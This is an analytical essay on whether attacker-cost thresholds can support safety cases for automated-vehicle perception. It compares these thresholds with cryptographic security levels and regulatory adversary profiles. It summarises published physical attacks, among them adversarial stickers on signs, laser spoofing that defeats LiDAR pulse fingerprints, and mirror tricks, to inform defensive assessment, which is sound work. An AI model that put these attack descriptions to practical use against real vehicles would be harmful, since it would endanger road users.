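# Attacker cost thresholds as a measure of how well vehicle perception resists attack

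## The claim that an attack would cost too much

An automated vehicle steers and brakes according to the output of its perception system, the sensors and software that detect and locate signs, lanes, road users and obstacles. In a physical attack, the attacker corrupts that output by altering the scene or the sensor signal, without breaking into the vehicle's computers. A sticker on a stop sign can do this, and so can a laser at the roadside.

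Makers can hardly rule out such attacks altogether, but they could argue that a system is acceptably safe because defeating it takes more money, skill, equipment or access than a defined adversary has. Such an argument belongs in a safety case, which uses structured reasoning and evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, and the safety case is central to them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

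### How a vehicle perceives the road, and how people interfere

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 attack studies, describes driving software as a chain of three modules. Perception turns raw sensor data into a list of objects with positions. Planning works out where the vehicle is, predicts how the other objects will move and chooses a path. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking. Each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can affect how the vehicle brakes.

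Vehicles perceive their surroundings mainly through cameras, LiDAR and radar. A neural network marks each object in a camera's image with a box, a label and a confidence score. Cameras are cheap and can be used to read signs, but they perform poorly in low light. LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their reflections. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has bounced off something about 30 metres away. Many of these measurements together form a point cloud, a rough three-dimensional model of the surroundings in which another network detects objects. Radar is similar but uses radio waves. It works well in fog and rain and measures speed directly, but it produces a coarser picture. Many vehicles combine data from these sensors, a technique called fusion, so that each sensor can make up for the others' weaknesses.

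The standard example of an attack on cameras uses traffic signs. An attacker computes a pattern that lowers a network's confidence that a stop sign is present, prints it on stickers and puts them on a real sign. The network then fails to detect the stop sign, although drivers still see it. A printed poster can also make the network detect a sign where there is none. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial vehicle models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle, but they worked every time against certain functions.

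In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked LiDAR with a roadside laser. The laser tracked the sensor on an approaching car and fired pulses stronger than the genuine reflections, which overwrote the real measurements. A test vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used driving program, failed to detect an obstacle the size of an SUV. With a different pulse pattern, the team also made nonexistent objects appear.

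Attackers can hide an object from the software or make it detect one that isn't there. Khan and colleagues describe attacks that instead shift the box the software uses to track an object, so that the vehicle gets the object's position wrong. Another variant swaps labels, so that the software identifies one sign as another.

The resources needed for an attack depend heavily on what the attacker knows about the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about how the system works internally and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie in between. Many black-box attackers rely on transfer, building an attack on a model they can inspect and hoping it also works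 on one they have never studied. Wang and colleagues tested this approach because carmakers do not publish their software.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes method to get round it. Some recent LiDARs, for instance, check incoming pulses for a fingerprint, which probably lies in the interval between two pulses. Very rapid firing can match the interval by chance, but it overheats the laser. Sato and colleagues used the sensor's scan timing to choose when to let the laser cool, which allowed them to fire more than 25 times as fast as in an earlier attack.

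### Why people rate effort and not a failure rate

Safety engineers are used to working with failure rates. Nobody can predict which stone will crack which windscreen, but over many vehicles and hours such events occur at a steady rate, and engineers can set a limit on that rate.

Suppose a perception system misses one stop sign in a million under the mix of weather, dirt and lighting normally found on roads. An attacker who knows what the missed sign looked like can reproduce it at a junction of their choice, and every car with that software may then miss it. The one-in-a-million rate still holds for ordinary traffic, but it does not predict what happens at that junction. The same problem applies to redundancy. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. But that independence holds only for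 accidental failures, and an attacker can look for an object that defeats both sensors. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which objects that disturbed camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time got past the redundancy checks.

Researchers have long tried to apply reliability methods to security. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) wanted to measure a system's ability to resist attack under actual conditions of use, and complained that the security levels of the day reflected little more than how many safeguards the designers had put in. They critically examined an analogy between system failure and security breach, which they called tentative. Researchers in that tradition proposed the attacker's effort as the variable in a model of how breaches occur. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002)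 proposed the cost of breaking into a system as the metric itself, so that buyers could compare products by it.

Car security engineers now take a similar approach. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, they rate the feasibility of each attack path on a four-step scale from very low to high. The software company itemis explains in *Attack Feasibility* that "attackers don't roll dice" but take the path of least effort, and that a motivated attacker acts as soon as the step is affordable. The easiest path therefore sets the rating for the whole threat.

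Safety and security reasoning are easy to mix up. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies both to the same perception network, with a safety analysis that covers severity, exposure and controllability and a security analysis that covers impact and feasibility. The paper rates a sticker that makes the network read a vehicle as empty road as high impact but medium feasibility, because of the effort of getting physically close. It also gives medium feasibility to an unfamiliar object that causes the network to fail, but because such inputs are rare. Rarity is a good reason for a low exposure score, but a weak reason for a low feasibility score when somebody puts the object in front of the car on purpose, as in the paper's own threat scenario.

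Chance still affects the cost of an attack. A sticker may work on seven approaches out of ten, so an attacker may have to try several times, and the cost can include those extra attempts. But a measure of effort doesn't include how likely anyone is to want to attack in the first place.

### The claim in exact form

In its exact form, the cost-threshold claim reads:

> For every attack path *p* that produces harm *H*, cost(*p*) > budget(*A*), for adversary profile *A*, over period *T*.

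An attack path is a complete series of steps from a standing start to the harmful effect. Where a path needs several steps, their costs add up. Where the attacker has a choice of paths, only the cheapest matters. The lowest cost at which any attack, known or unknown, produces *H* at any time during *T* is the cost floor:

> floor(*H*, *T*) = the minimum of cost(*p*) over all paths *p* that produce *H*, at any moment in *T*

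A maker can set the cost threshold *B* at or somewhat above the adversary's budget and state the whole claim as floor(*H*, *T*) > *B*.

The floor is the cost of the cheapest attack, so a strong defence against one attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laser attack that hides an obstacle costs €15,000, a painted board that hides it costs €400, and the threshold is €10,000. The floor is then at most €400, well below the threshold, and a better LiDAR that raises the price of the laser attack to €50,000 would not raise it.

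A maker has to specify all four parts of the claim (harm, paths, adversary and period) before anyone can test it.

"The attacker fools the camera" is too vague to define a harm. It could mean that a network misreads one image, that a sign never reaches the dashboard, or that a car drives through a junction. Wang and colleagues found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect it, while a fake sign needs to be detected only once. Some hiding attacks that succeeded roughly 50 to 90 per cent of the time on the older measures succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time or less once the researchers accounted for this memory. Hiding a sign and faking one can therefore cost an attacker very different amounts, even on the same car.

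The paths are harder to pin down, since "every" includes those that nobody has thought of yet. Khan and colleagues sort the literature into 20 attack methods and expect new ones to emerge. Mirrors are a fair example of what a list can miss. Earlier work on deceiving LiDAR had concentrated on active methods such as false laser pulses, but *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed that flat mirrors can add and remove objects without any electronics.

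The adversary profile is a written description of the attacker that the system should resist, including their budget, skills, access and aims. A criminal group may easily afford an attack whose cost floor would stop a teenager, so calling an attack "too expensive" is meaningful only when the profile specifies the attacker.

According to itemis, attacks almost always become more feasible over time, as new tools and published exploits appear. An attack path that looked hard when engineers drew up the concept can be trivial years later, while the cars are still on the road. A claim that holds on the day of approval may therefore fail well before the period *T* ends.

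### Three claims that are easily confused

People slide easily between three statements: that no attack exists, that no attack is known, and that every attack costs more than *B*.

The strongest claim is that no attack exists, and researchers can prove it only for restricted kinds of attack. NIST describes randomised smoothing, a method that takes a classifier's most likely answer under random noise and gives a mathematical guarantee against changes to the image below a stated size. The guarantee typically covers only some of the test images. Formal verification, which applies mathematical proof to the network itself, is limited by scale and by the computation it requires. A poster over a whole sign will usually change the image by more than the guarantee allows, and a guarantee for camera images does not cover a laser aimed at the LiDAR.

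A claim that no attack is known depends as much on who has looked for one as on the system. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and stronger attackers have then broken them; one team bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another bypassed thirteen defences. The search for attacks on vehicles has also been patchy. Only 15 of the studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed include real-world tests, and they warn that a gap in the literature does not necessarily mean that an attack is impossible.

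The claim that every attack costs more than *B* can be true even if attacks exist and their full instructions are public. If no attack exists, the claim is true for any *B*. When no attack is known, however, we can't conclude anything about cost, because the first one found may be cheap. A single demonstrated attack that costs less than *B* refutes the claim, no matter how many expensive attacks are also known.

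A fourth statement, that the cheapest attack *found so far* costs more than *B*, closely resembles the cost claim. A testing team can usually report this, and cryptographers state security levels in the same way, by the work the best known attack requires. The cost of the cheapest known attack is an upper bound on the cost floor, so to make the cost claim, a maker needs some further reason to think that nothing much cheaper remains to be found.

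### What "more than" means when cost has several parts

Attack cost covers everything an attack requires: money, time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* gives a similar list: the attacker's education, skill and experience, the resources used, computing time and hours of work. According to itemis, the most common rating method under ISO/SAE 21434 has five factors, none of which is money: elapsed time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the item, window of opportunity and equipment. A claim that an attack would cost more than some threshold therefore needs a rule for comparing costs made up of different factors.

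One option is to convert all of an attack's costs into money, but the total then depends on the rate used for the attacker's time. Suppose a sticker attack takes €200 of printing and three months of work by a machine-learning specialist. At €10,000 a month, the attack costs €30,200, well above a threshold of €10,000. A doctoral student who does the same work out of curiosity spends only €200, which is below the threshold. Only the price of the attacker's time differs, so the adversary profile should specify the rate.

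The alternative is to compare each requirement of an attack separately with the attacker profile. An attacker needs to meet all the requirements at once, so an attack path is ruled out if even one exceeds what the profile allows, such as access to the target's software or skill in optics. This avoids arbitrary prices but ignores that attackers can substitute one resource for another. An attacker with plenty of money and no expertise could hire an optics engineer, yet this method would rule out any attack that requires skill in optics. Patience can likewise make up for a lack of inside knowledge.

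Comparing costs component by component also means that there is no single minimum cost. An attack that takes €200 and three months cannot be ranked against one that takes €15,000 and a weekend without an exchange rate between money and time. A maker who refuses to set one must list every attack that no other attack beats on all components, and show for each one that the adversary lacks at least one thing the attack requires.

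## Security levels in cryptography and how far the comparison holds

Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack by the computation it needs. A security level of n bits means that the best known attack on a system needs about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths*, the documentation of a commercial security product, treats 128 bits as the modern minimum, or about 3.4 × 10^38 operations.

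### From bits to money

A security level can be much lower than the number of bits in the key. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles data with a secret key. Nobody knows a practical attack much better than trying the keys one by one, so a 128-bit key gives a level of about 128 bits. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who factors the product can work out the private key. Factoring takes far less work than trying every key, so RSA needs a 3,072-bit key to reach the same level.

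NIST's current guidance, *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker, 2020), accepts 112 bits of security for new protection through 2030 and requires 128 bits from 2031. A draft successor (NIST, 2025) leaves such dates to a separate document.

We can convert a security level in bits to a dollar cost if we know the speed and price of the attacker's hardware. We assume that a rented graphics processor (GPU) tests ten billion keys a second and costs $2 an hour, which are round figures of the right order for current hardware. One dollar then buys 1.8 × 10^13 guesses, and dividing 2^n, the number of possible n-bit keys, by that figure gives the dollar cost of trying every key.

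| Level | Number of keys | Cost of trying them all | Time with a million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | $4,000 | 7 seconds |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | $67 billion | 4 years |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10^33 | $2.9 × 10^20 | 16 billion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | $1.9 × 10^25 | 10^15 years |

A brute-force search finds the right key halfway through on average, which lowers the security level by one bit. A GPU that is ten times faster for the same price lowers it by a little over three bits. These corrections determine whether a hobbyist can afford the attack at 56 bits, but they make no difference at 128 bits, so nobody has to know what a GPU costs before relying on a 128-bit cipher.

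Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and colleagues expressed key strength in money in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (1996). They listed attackers by budget, from a hacker with $400 to an intelligence agency with $300 million, and calculated how long each would need to recover a key and how much each key would cost. For a 56-bit key, the hacker would need 38 years, while the agency would need 12 seconds and spend $38. They recommended at least 75 bits for new systems, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years. Like the cost-threshold claim for a vehicle, their recommendation involves a harm, an adversary with a budget, and a period.

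### How earlier estimates fared

The US government adopted the cipher DES, which has a 56-bit key, in 1977. That year, Diffie and Hellman estimated in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* that a $20 million machine with a million chips could try every key in about a day. Officials disputed the figure and thought such a machine was much further off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, ended the dispute in 1998 by building a key-search machine for less than $250,000. It needed about nine days to try every key, compared with about one for the 1977 design, but it found the key to a public challenge in 56 hours. The EFF's machine only tried keys, so DES lost its protection mainly because computing got cheaper, as people had expected for two decades.

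Better mathematics and cheaper computing both lowered the cost of attacking SHA-1. SHA-1 condenses a file into a 160-bit fingerprint, and an attacker who finds two files with the same fingerprint, a collision, can pass one off as the other. Finding a collision by brute force takes about 2^80 operations. A method published in 2005 cut that to about 2^69, and later work cut it further. In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel, who put the price of a collision at $2.77 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017. Three years later Leurent and Peyrin produced a harder and more useful kind, in which the attacker chooses how both files begin. Their computing cost $75,000, according to the encyclopaedia article *Level of security*, and they estimated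 that an ordinary collision would have cost $11,000. Walker was right that the price would fall, but by 2020 his forecast was several times too high.

Logjam, an attack that Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), exposed a different mistake, that of estimating the cost per connection when one large expense covers many connections. Diffie-Hellman lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, using a large prime number that need not be secret. A great many servers therefore used the same few primes, but most of the work in breaking a connection depends only on the prime. After about a week of computing on one 512-bit prime, the team could break any single connection that used it in about a minute, and 82 per cent of the vulnerable web servers used that prime. They judged that an intelligence agency could afford the same preparation for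 a 1,024-bit prime, and that breaking one such prime would expose connections to 18 per cent of the million most popular secure websites.

### Attacks found with AI in 2026

Two RSA challenge numbers were factored within 16 days in September 2026. Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, which *New RSA number factored* puts at a security level of 74 bits. Weis (2026) then published the factors of an 896-bit number in *RSA-896*. The usual formula gives that number a security level of about 75 bits. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the run took ten days and used about 30 GPU-years of computing time.

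At $2 an hour, 30 GPU-years come to about $530,000. But *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the GPUs were idle, so the extra spending may have been small. Even in cryptography, then, the price of an attack depends on what the attacker already has. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks the records, estimates that the 2,048-bit keys in everyday use are about 35 billion times harder to factor. It attributes the new records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

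HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message), lost more security. Its designers had entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that quantum computers cannot break, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The symmetry makes a faster attack possible, and HAWK would need keys twice as large to restore its intended security level. For the small version HAWK-256, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. At the prices assumed in the table above, the cost fell from about $1 million to less than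 two cents, although one step of this attack costs more than one guess at a key. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no software in use had to change.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency that sets cryptographic rules for classified and military networks, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weaken some current cryptography. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA told operators to remove several methods without stating that anyone had broken them, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA with a nominal level of about 128 bits, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. The security researcher Steven Bellovin read the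 guidance similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and took the continued approval of RSA as a sign that factoring has not become easier. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not publish the methods.

A security level is also an estimate. Nobody has proved that breaking AES or RSA takes as much work as their security levels indicate. A general proof that public-key encryption is hard to break would also settle whether P equals NP, a central open problem in computer science. It would be unfair to ask vehicle makers to prove a minimum attack cost when cryptographers have not proved a minimum amount of work for breaking these ciphers.

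### Units, results and scrutiny

Cryptographers can still rely on these estimates for several reasons. They measure work in one agreed unit, and an attack either succeeds or fails clearly. Many people have publicly tried to break the system, often for decades. A longer key increases the attacker's work exponentially but the defender's only a little. Each user also has their own secret.

The agreed unit is less uniform than it looks. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a new quantum algorithm against structured lattices, the mathematics behind several of NIST's newest standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of outside cryptographers, points out that quantum computation costs far more than classical computation of comparable scale. A quantum operation therefore should not count the same as a classical one. NIST has added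 the security categories from its competition to the draft guidance, and these rank a scheme by comparing the work of breaking it with the work of breaking a reference cipher or hash function.

The unit of attacker cost is even harder to define for vehicles than for cryptography, since an attack on a car also takes workshop skills and a place at the roadside. A manufacturer can reply that people only have to agree on a unit. A published scale that set the value of a month of expert work relative to a €5,000 laser would let two laboratories compare results, even if its exchange rates were somewhat arbitrary. If agreement is enough, attacker cost thresholds for vehicles differ from cryptographic security levels only in degree.

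It is easy to check whether an attack on a cipher has worked. Weis posted two long numbers, and anyone can multiply them to confirm that they are the factors. The chance of success is also known in advance, since an attacker who tries a thousandth of the possible keys has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the right one. Success is harder to define for a sticker on a road sign, which may work at 30 km/h and fail at 50, or work only in shade. The best answer is to include a threshold in the definition of harm, for example that the car runs the sign on at least half of its approaches in daylight between 30 and 50 km/h. The attacker's cost then depends on the percentage chosen, but testers can work with that. Cryptographers make similar distinctions, such as the one between the two kinds of SHA-1 collision.

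A more serious difference is that near misses help an attacker against a neural network but not against a cipher. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces gibberish, just like a completely wrong key, so the attacker can't tell that it was close. A bicycle lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 combinations, but if each wheel clicks at its right digit, a thief needs at most 40 tries. A neural network's confidence score gives an attacker similar feedback. If a sticker's pattern lowers the score for a stop sign from 0.9 to 0.8, the sticker has failed, but the attacker has found a change worth keeping. By repeating this process, the attacker can reach a working pattern after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

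A production car does not show the scores, which makes the attacker's search harder. The driver sees at most whether the sign appears on the dashboard. Attackers who could not look inside the system have done poorly, and most of the stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect. But an attacker who extracts the network from a purchased car can read the scores, and one who cannot extract it may still learn from repeated tests where the detection starts to fail. A well-designed cipher differs in kind, because even someone who knows its whole design gets no useful information about a nearly correct key.

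Vehicle perception has received far less scrutiny than cryptography. People have studied factoring for about 350 years, according to SMBlog. AES dates from 2001, and Anthropic calls it one of the most closely examined encryption algorithms. Mythos found a faster attack on AES, but only on a version with 7 of its 10 rounds, and the attack needs 2^105 chosen messages. Carmakers, by contrast, keep their perception networks secret, only a minority of published studies include real-world tests, and a software update can replace a network that researchers spent a year examining.

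A maker can get some of the missing scrutiny by opening a system to outside testers and paying for successful attacks. AI may make such work much faster, as with HAWK, where it found in 60 hours of computing what reviewers had missed in two years. Attackers can use the same tools. Even long scrutiny is only evidence of security. SIKE, another candidate in NIST's competitions, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop, and the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 were in systems that people already trusted. Vehicle perception has much weaker evidence of the same type, so this is again a difference of degree.

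### Key length and secrets

The cryptographer's great advantage is that a little more work for the defender means vastly more for the attacker. AES uses 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so the longer key requires roughly 40 per cent more computation but raises the number of possible keys from 2^128 to 2^256. The trade-off is less favourable in some other systems. RSA needs 1,024 more key bits to raise its security level from 112 to 128 bits, and doubling the size of HAWK's keys would remove much of its appeal. Designers can still choose the security margin, and a cipher with ten spare bits can withstand an attack that is 800 times faster, because the speedup lowers its security level by less than ten bits.

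Perception has no known equivalent of key length. A maker can use a larger network, collect more training data, or train the network on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Any of these may make an attack more expensive, but there is no reason to expect each step to double the cost. There is also a difference in kind, because a car has to respond to things that strangers put in front of it. A cipher can reject every message that lacks the right key, but a car must stop for a child or for a sign that a road crew put up this morning, and neither has a key. Digital maps or signed radio messages could confirm permanent signs, but not everything on the road.

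A cost threshold can be useful without exponential growth. The American testing organisation UL gives the rating TL-30 to a safe that withstands 30 minutes of work with common tools, and buyers find the rating useful although nobody thinks the safe unbreakable. A vehicle maker could reasonably ask for no more than that, but such a threshold leaves only a thin margin against new methods of attack. A method that made attacks a thousand times cheaper would cut the cost of a €15,000 attack on a car to €15, while a 128-bit cipher would still have 118 bits of security and remain out of reach.

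Under Kerckhoffs's principle, cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. Each user has a different key and can replace a lost one in seconds. A carmaker keeps the network itself secret, but thousands of vehicles carry identical copies, and an attacker can buy one of the vehicles and take it apart. Once the network leaks, the maker has to train a new one and repeat the safety tests before releasing it. The fleet is in much the same position as the servers that shared one prime in the Logjam attack. An attacker could do the hardest computation once for that prime and reuse the result against every server.

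A maker could train a hundred variants of its perception network and distribute them at random among its cars, so that an attacker would not know which one a given car used. This would help to the extent that the variants made different mistakes, but networks trained on similar images for the same task often share weaknesses, and attacks can transfer between them. Each variant would also need its own safety tests, whereas a new cipher key needs none. Even if each variant required a completely different sticker to fool it, a hundred equally likely variants would provide less than seven bits of secrecy.

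### Sensor timing as a key

Some defences do give the sensor a secret. The clearest example is the LiDAR pulse fingerprint, an interval between pulses that the attacker should not be able to predict, though Sato and colleagues got past it.

We can state the strength of such a fingerprint in bits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sensor chooses among 256 intervals, an 8-bit secret, and takes 500,000 measurements a second. An attacker who guesses once per measurement gets about 2,000 false points a second past the check. These correct guesses only need to be numerous enough to form an obstacle, whereas a wrong guess at a cipher's key gains the attacker nothing and leaves the whole key still to be guessed.

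But the maker can lengthen the code. With four pulses per measurement, the sensor has three intervals to vary, which gives 24 bits, and on the same figures one false point would get through about every 34 seconds. This comes close to a real key length. Physics limits how long the code can be. The pulses have to share an eye-safe amount of light, so adding pulses makes each one weaker and shortens the sensor's range, and all of them have to fit into the time for one measurement.

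Instead of guessing the code, an attacker might receive the pulses and send back a copy. If the code changes unpredictably every time, the attacker cannot send the copy before the original arrives. Since nothing travels faster than light, the false point then cannot appear closer to the car than the attacker's own device. This guarantee is stronger than most perception defences can offer, but it does not stop someone from blinding the sensor with bright light.

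In *PyCRA* (2015), Shoukry and colleagues proposed that a sensor switch off its transmitter at random moments, because any signal that still arrives must come from another source. Shin and colleagues replied in *Sampling Race* (2016) that an attacker with fast enough electronics can detect the silence and stop transmitting in time. Both sides can keep buying faster electronics, which raises the cost, but neither gains the exponential advantage that a longer key gives a defender in cryptography.

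Even a perfect fingerprint on a laser pulse would prove only that the light came from the sensor. A mirror or a painted board returns genuine pulses with the right code. Cameras send out no light, so they have nothing to mark. A maker can claim protection comparable to a cryptographic key against false laser pulses, but the minimum cost of attacking the whole car is still set by the cheapest board or sticker that works.

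### Whether fusion multiplies the cost

Combining sensors could make the attacker's work grow exponentially, but only if the attacker can't test attacks on each sensor separately. In cryptography, if two systems each hold a secret of n bits and the attacker must guess both at once, the work is 2^n × 2^n guesses, or 2n bits. If the attacker can test each guess separately, the work is 2^n + 2^n guesses, one bit more than for a single system.

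Cryptographers learned from DES that key length can overstate security. Encrypting a message twice under two 56-bit keys uses 112 bits of key, but Diffie and Hellman showed in 1977 that an attacker can break it in about 2^57 operations. The attacker works forwards from the message and backwards from the ciphertext, stores the results and looks for a match in the middle, which takes an enormous amount of memory. Mythos's attack on shortened AES is also a type of meet-in-the-middle attack.

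Fusion mostly resembles the case in which the attacker can test each part alone. Someone who buys the sensors can develop a camera attack and a LiDAR attack separately. If the camera attack costs €2,000 and the LiDAR attack €15,000 (again, invented figures), defeating both sensors costs about €17,000 plus the cost of coordinating the two attacks. A single object that disturbs both sensors may cost less.

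The rule for combining the sensors determines whether an attacker must pay to defeat both. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, hiding an obstacle requires both attacks, which together cost €17,000, but making the car brake for nothing requires only the cheaper one, at €2,000. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, hiding an obstacle costs €2,000 and making the car brake for nothing costs €17,000. Real fusion software weighs the sensors in more complicated ways, but a maker who quotes a single price for "defeating fusion" omits the cost of one of these outcomes.

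Adding types of sensor can multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs. If a camera attack and a LiDAR attack each work on one approach in ten, independently of each other, both work together on one approach in a hundred. Adding a radar attack with the same success rate makes it one in a thousand. Each new type of sensor then multiplies the expected number of approaches by ten for a fixed price, which is the strongest argument for comparing fusion with key length. The argument holds only while the attacks are unreliable. If each attack works nine times in ten, the attacker needs fewer than two approaches on average to defeat all three sensors. The maker also soon runs out of new types of sensor, and a fifth camera adds little when the same sticker is in view of all five.

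## Which adversary the threshold is set against

The adversary profile sets the budget that a cost threshold has to match or exceed, but it also affects the cost itself. A laser attack requires equipment beside the road. An attacker who doesn't mind arrest can stand there all afternoon until it works, while a more cautious one has to build something that runs unattended, which takes more money and skill. Because the cost of a path *p* depends on the adversary *A*, the claim should read cost(*p*, *A*) > budget(*A*).

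### What a profile has to state

A usable profile covers money, time, skills, inside knowledge, access, willingness to be caught and aim.

The monetary cost of an attack should include only what the attacker must spend beyond what they already own. The US research organisation RAND (2024) noted this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to protect advanced AI models from theft. State hackers reuse the tools they develop, so one more attack costs them far less than developing it from scratch. A student whose department already owns a suitable laser has the same advantage on a smaller scale.

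Skills and inside knowledge need separate entries because inside knowledge is harder to buy. An attacker can hire an optics engineer, but few people have worked on a given maker's perception network, and most of them would break a contract by helping. Access covers which roads, vehicles and parts the attacker can reach, and for how long.

The attacker's aim determines which harm matters and how reliably the attack has to work. Someone who wants a video to post online needs only one success in fifty tries, but an extortionist who threatens to halt a taxi fleet has to be able to do it on demand.

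Stating the number of attackers also helps. RAND estimated the feasibility of each theft method for a single operation, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises when many people try. If each vandal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a pattern that works, a single vandal is hardly a worry, but about ten out of ten thousand would succeed.

### Existing ways to describe an adversary

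American nuclear regulation has the most formal adversary profile. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines a design basis threat as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system must withstand. The *Purpose and scope* section of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out two, one for sabotage and one for theft of nuclear material, but gives no budget for either. The attackers have military training, know which equipment to destroy, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may have help from an insider, and are "willing to kill or be killed". They can arrive in several groups by land or water, and the sabotage threat also includes vehicle bombs.

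It gives no number of attackers either. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that revised the profile after the attacks of September 2001, explains that the commission keeps such details in documents that only cleared people may read. Some members of the public wanted plants to defend against at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers in 2001, but the commission disagreed. It described the profile as the features against which private guards "should reasonably have to defend". The profile is therefore partly a forecast of who might attack and partly a decision about who is responsible for what.

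Aircraft are the clearest case, because the rule covers attacks by land, water and the internet but not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. When the NRC first proposed the rule, it thought airports and airlines could best prevent attacks by air. A carmaker could similarly argue that road authorities should look after road signs. That may be a fair division of labour, but leaving aircraft out of the profile does not make a reactor any safer from them.

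NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June 2026, comes close to a cost threshold. A plant owner would look for "achievable target sets", which are combinations of equipment and safeguards that the design basis adversary could defeat to cause a radiation release above a set dose. An owner who found none, even without counting on guards, alarms or operators, would be exempt from most of the physical protection rules for reactors. An owner who found none only because guards or alarms would intervene would have to keep those measures working. Vehicle regulators could make the same distinction between a perception system that resists attack by itself and one that depends on staff who watch the fleet and send out updates.

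It therefore matters who writes the adversary profile. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, calls the proposal simply a way to save reactor owners money. Whether or not he is right about the motive, anyone who pays for protection benefits when the profile describes a weaker adversary. Carmakers have the same incentive, which is a good reason for a regulator or an independent body to set the profile.

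IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades the attacker instead. Engineers divide a plant into zones, assess the risks and give each zone a target security level, according to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the industry alliance ISAGCA. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse, according to SEW-Eurodrive's *Meaning of the security level*. Higher levels describe the attacker by means, resources, skills and motivation. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* describes a level 3 attacker as having sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to such systems and moderate motivation. At level 4, the resources are "extended" and the motivation is high.

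A vehicle maker could borrow the idea of zones and set a higher threshold for emergency braking on a motorway than for a misread parking sign. The grades are less useful, because two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether €50,000 is moderate. The grades for motivation, money and knowledge also rise together from one level to the next, so a furious former employee with €500 and excellent inside knowledge fits no level. PERA also objects that levels based on the attacker make it hard to compare a cybersecurity risk with the other risks a company could spend money on. Many companies therefore define their levels by the consequences of an attack.

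RAND put figures on its attackers. It sorted hacking operations into five categories of "operational capacity", and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same definitions:

| Category | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
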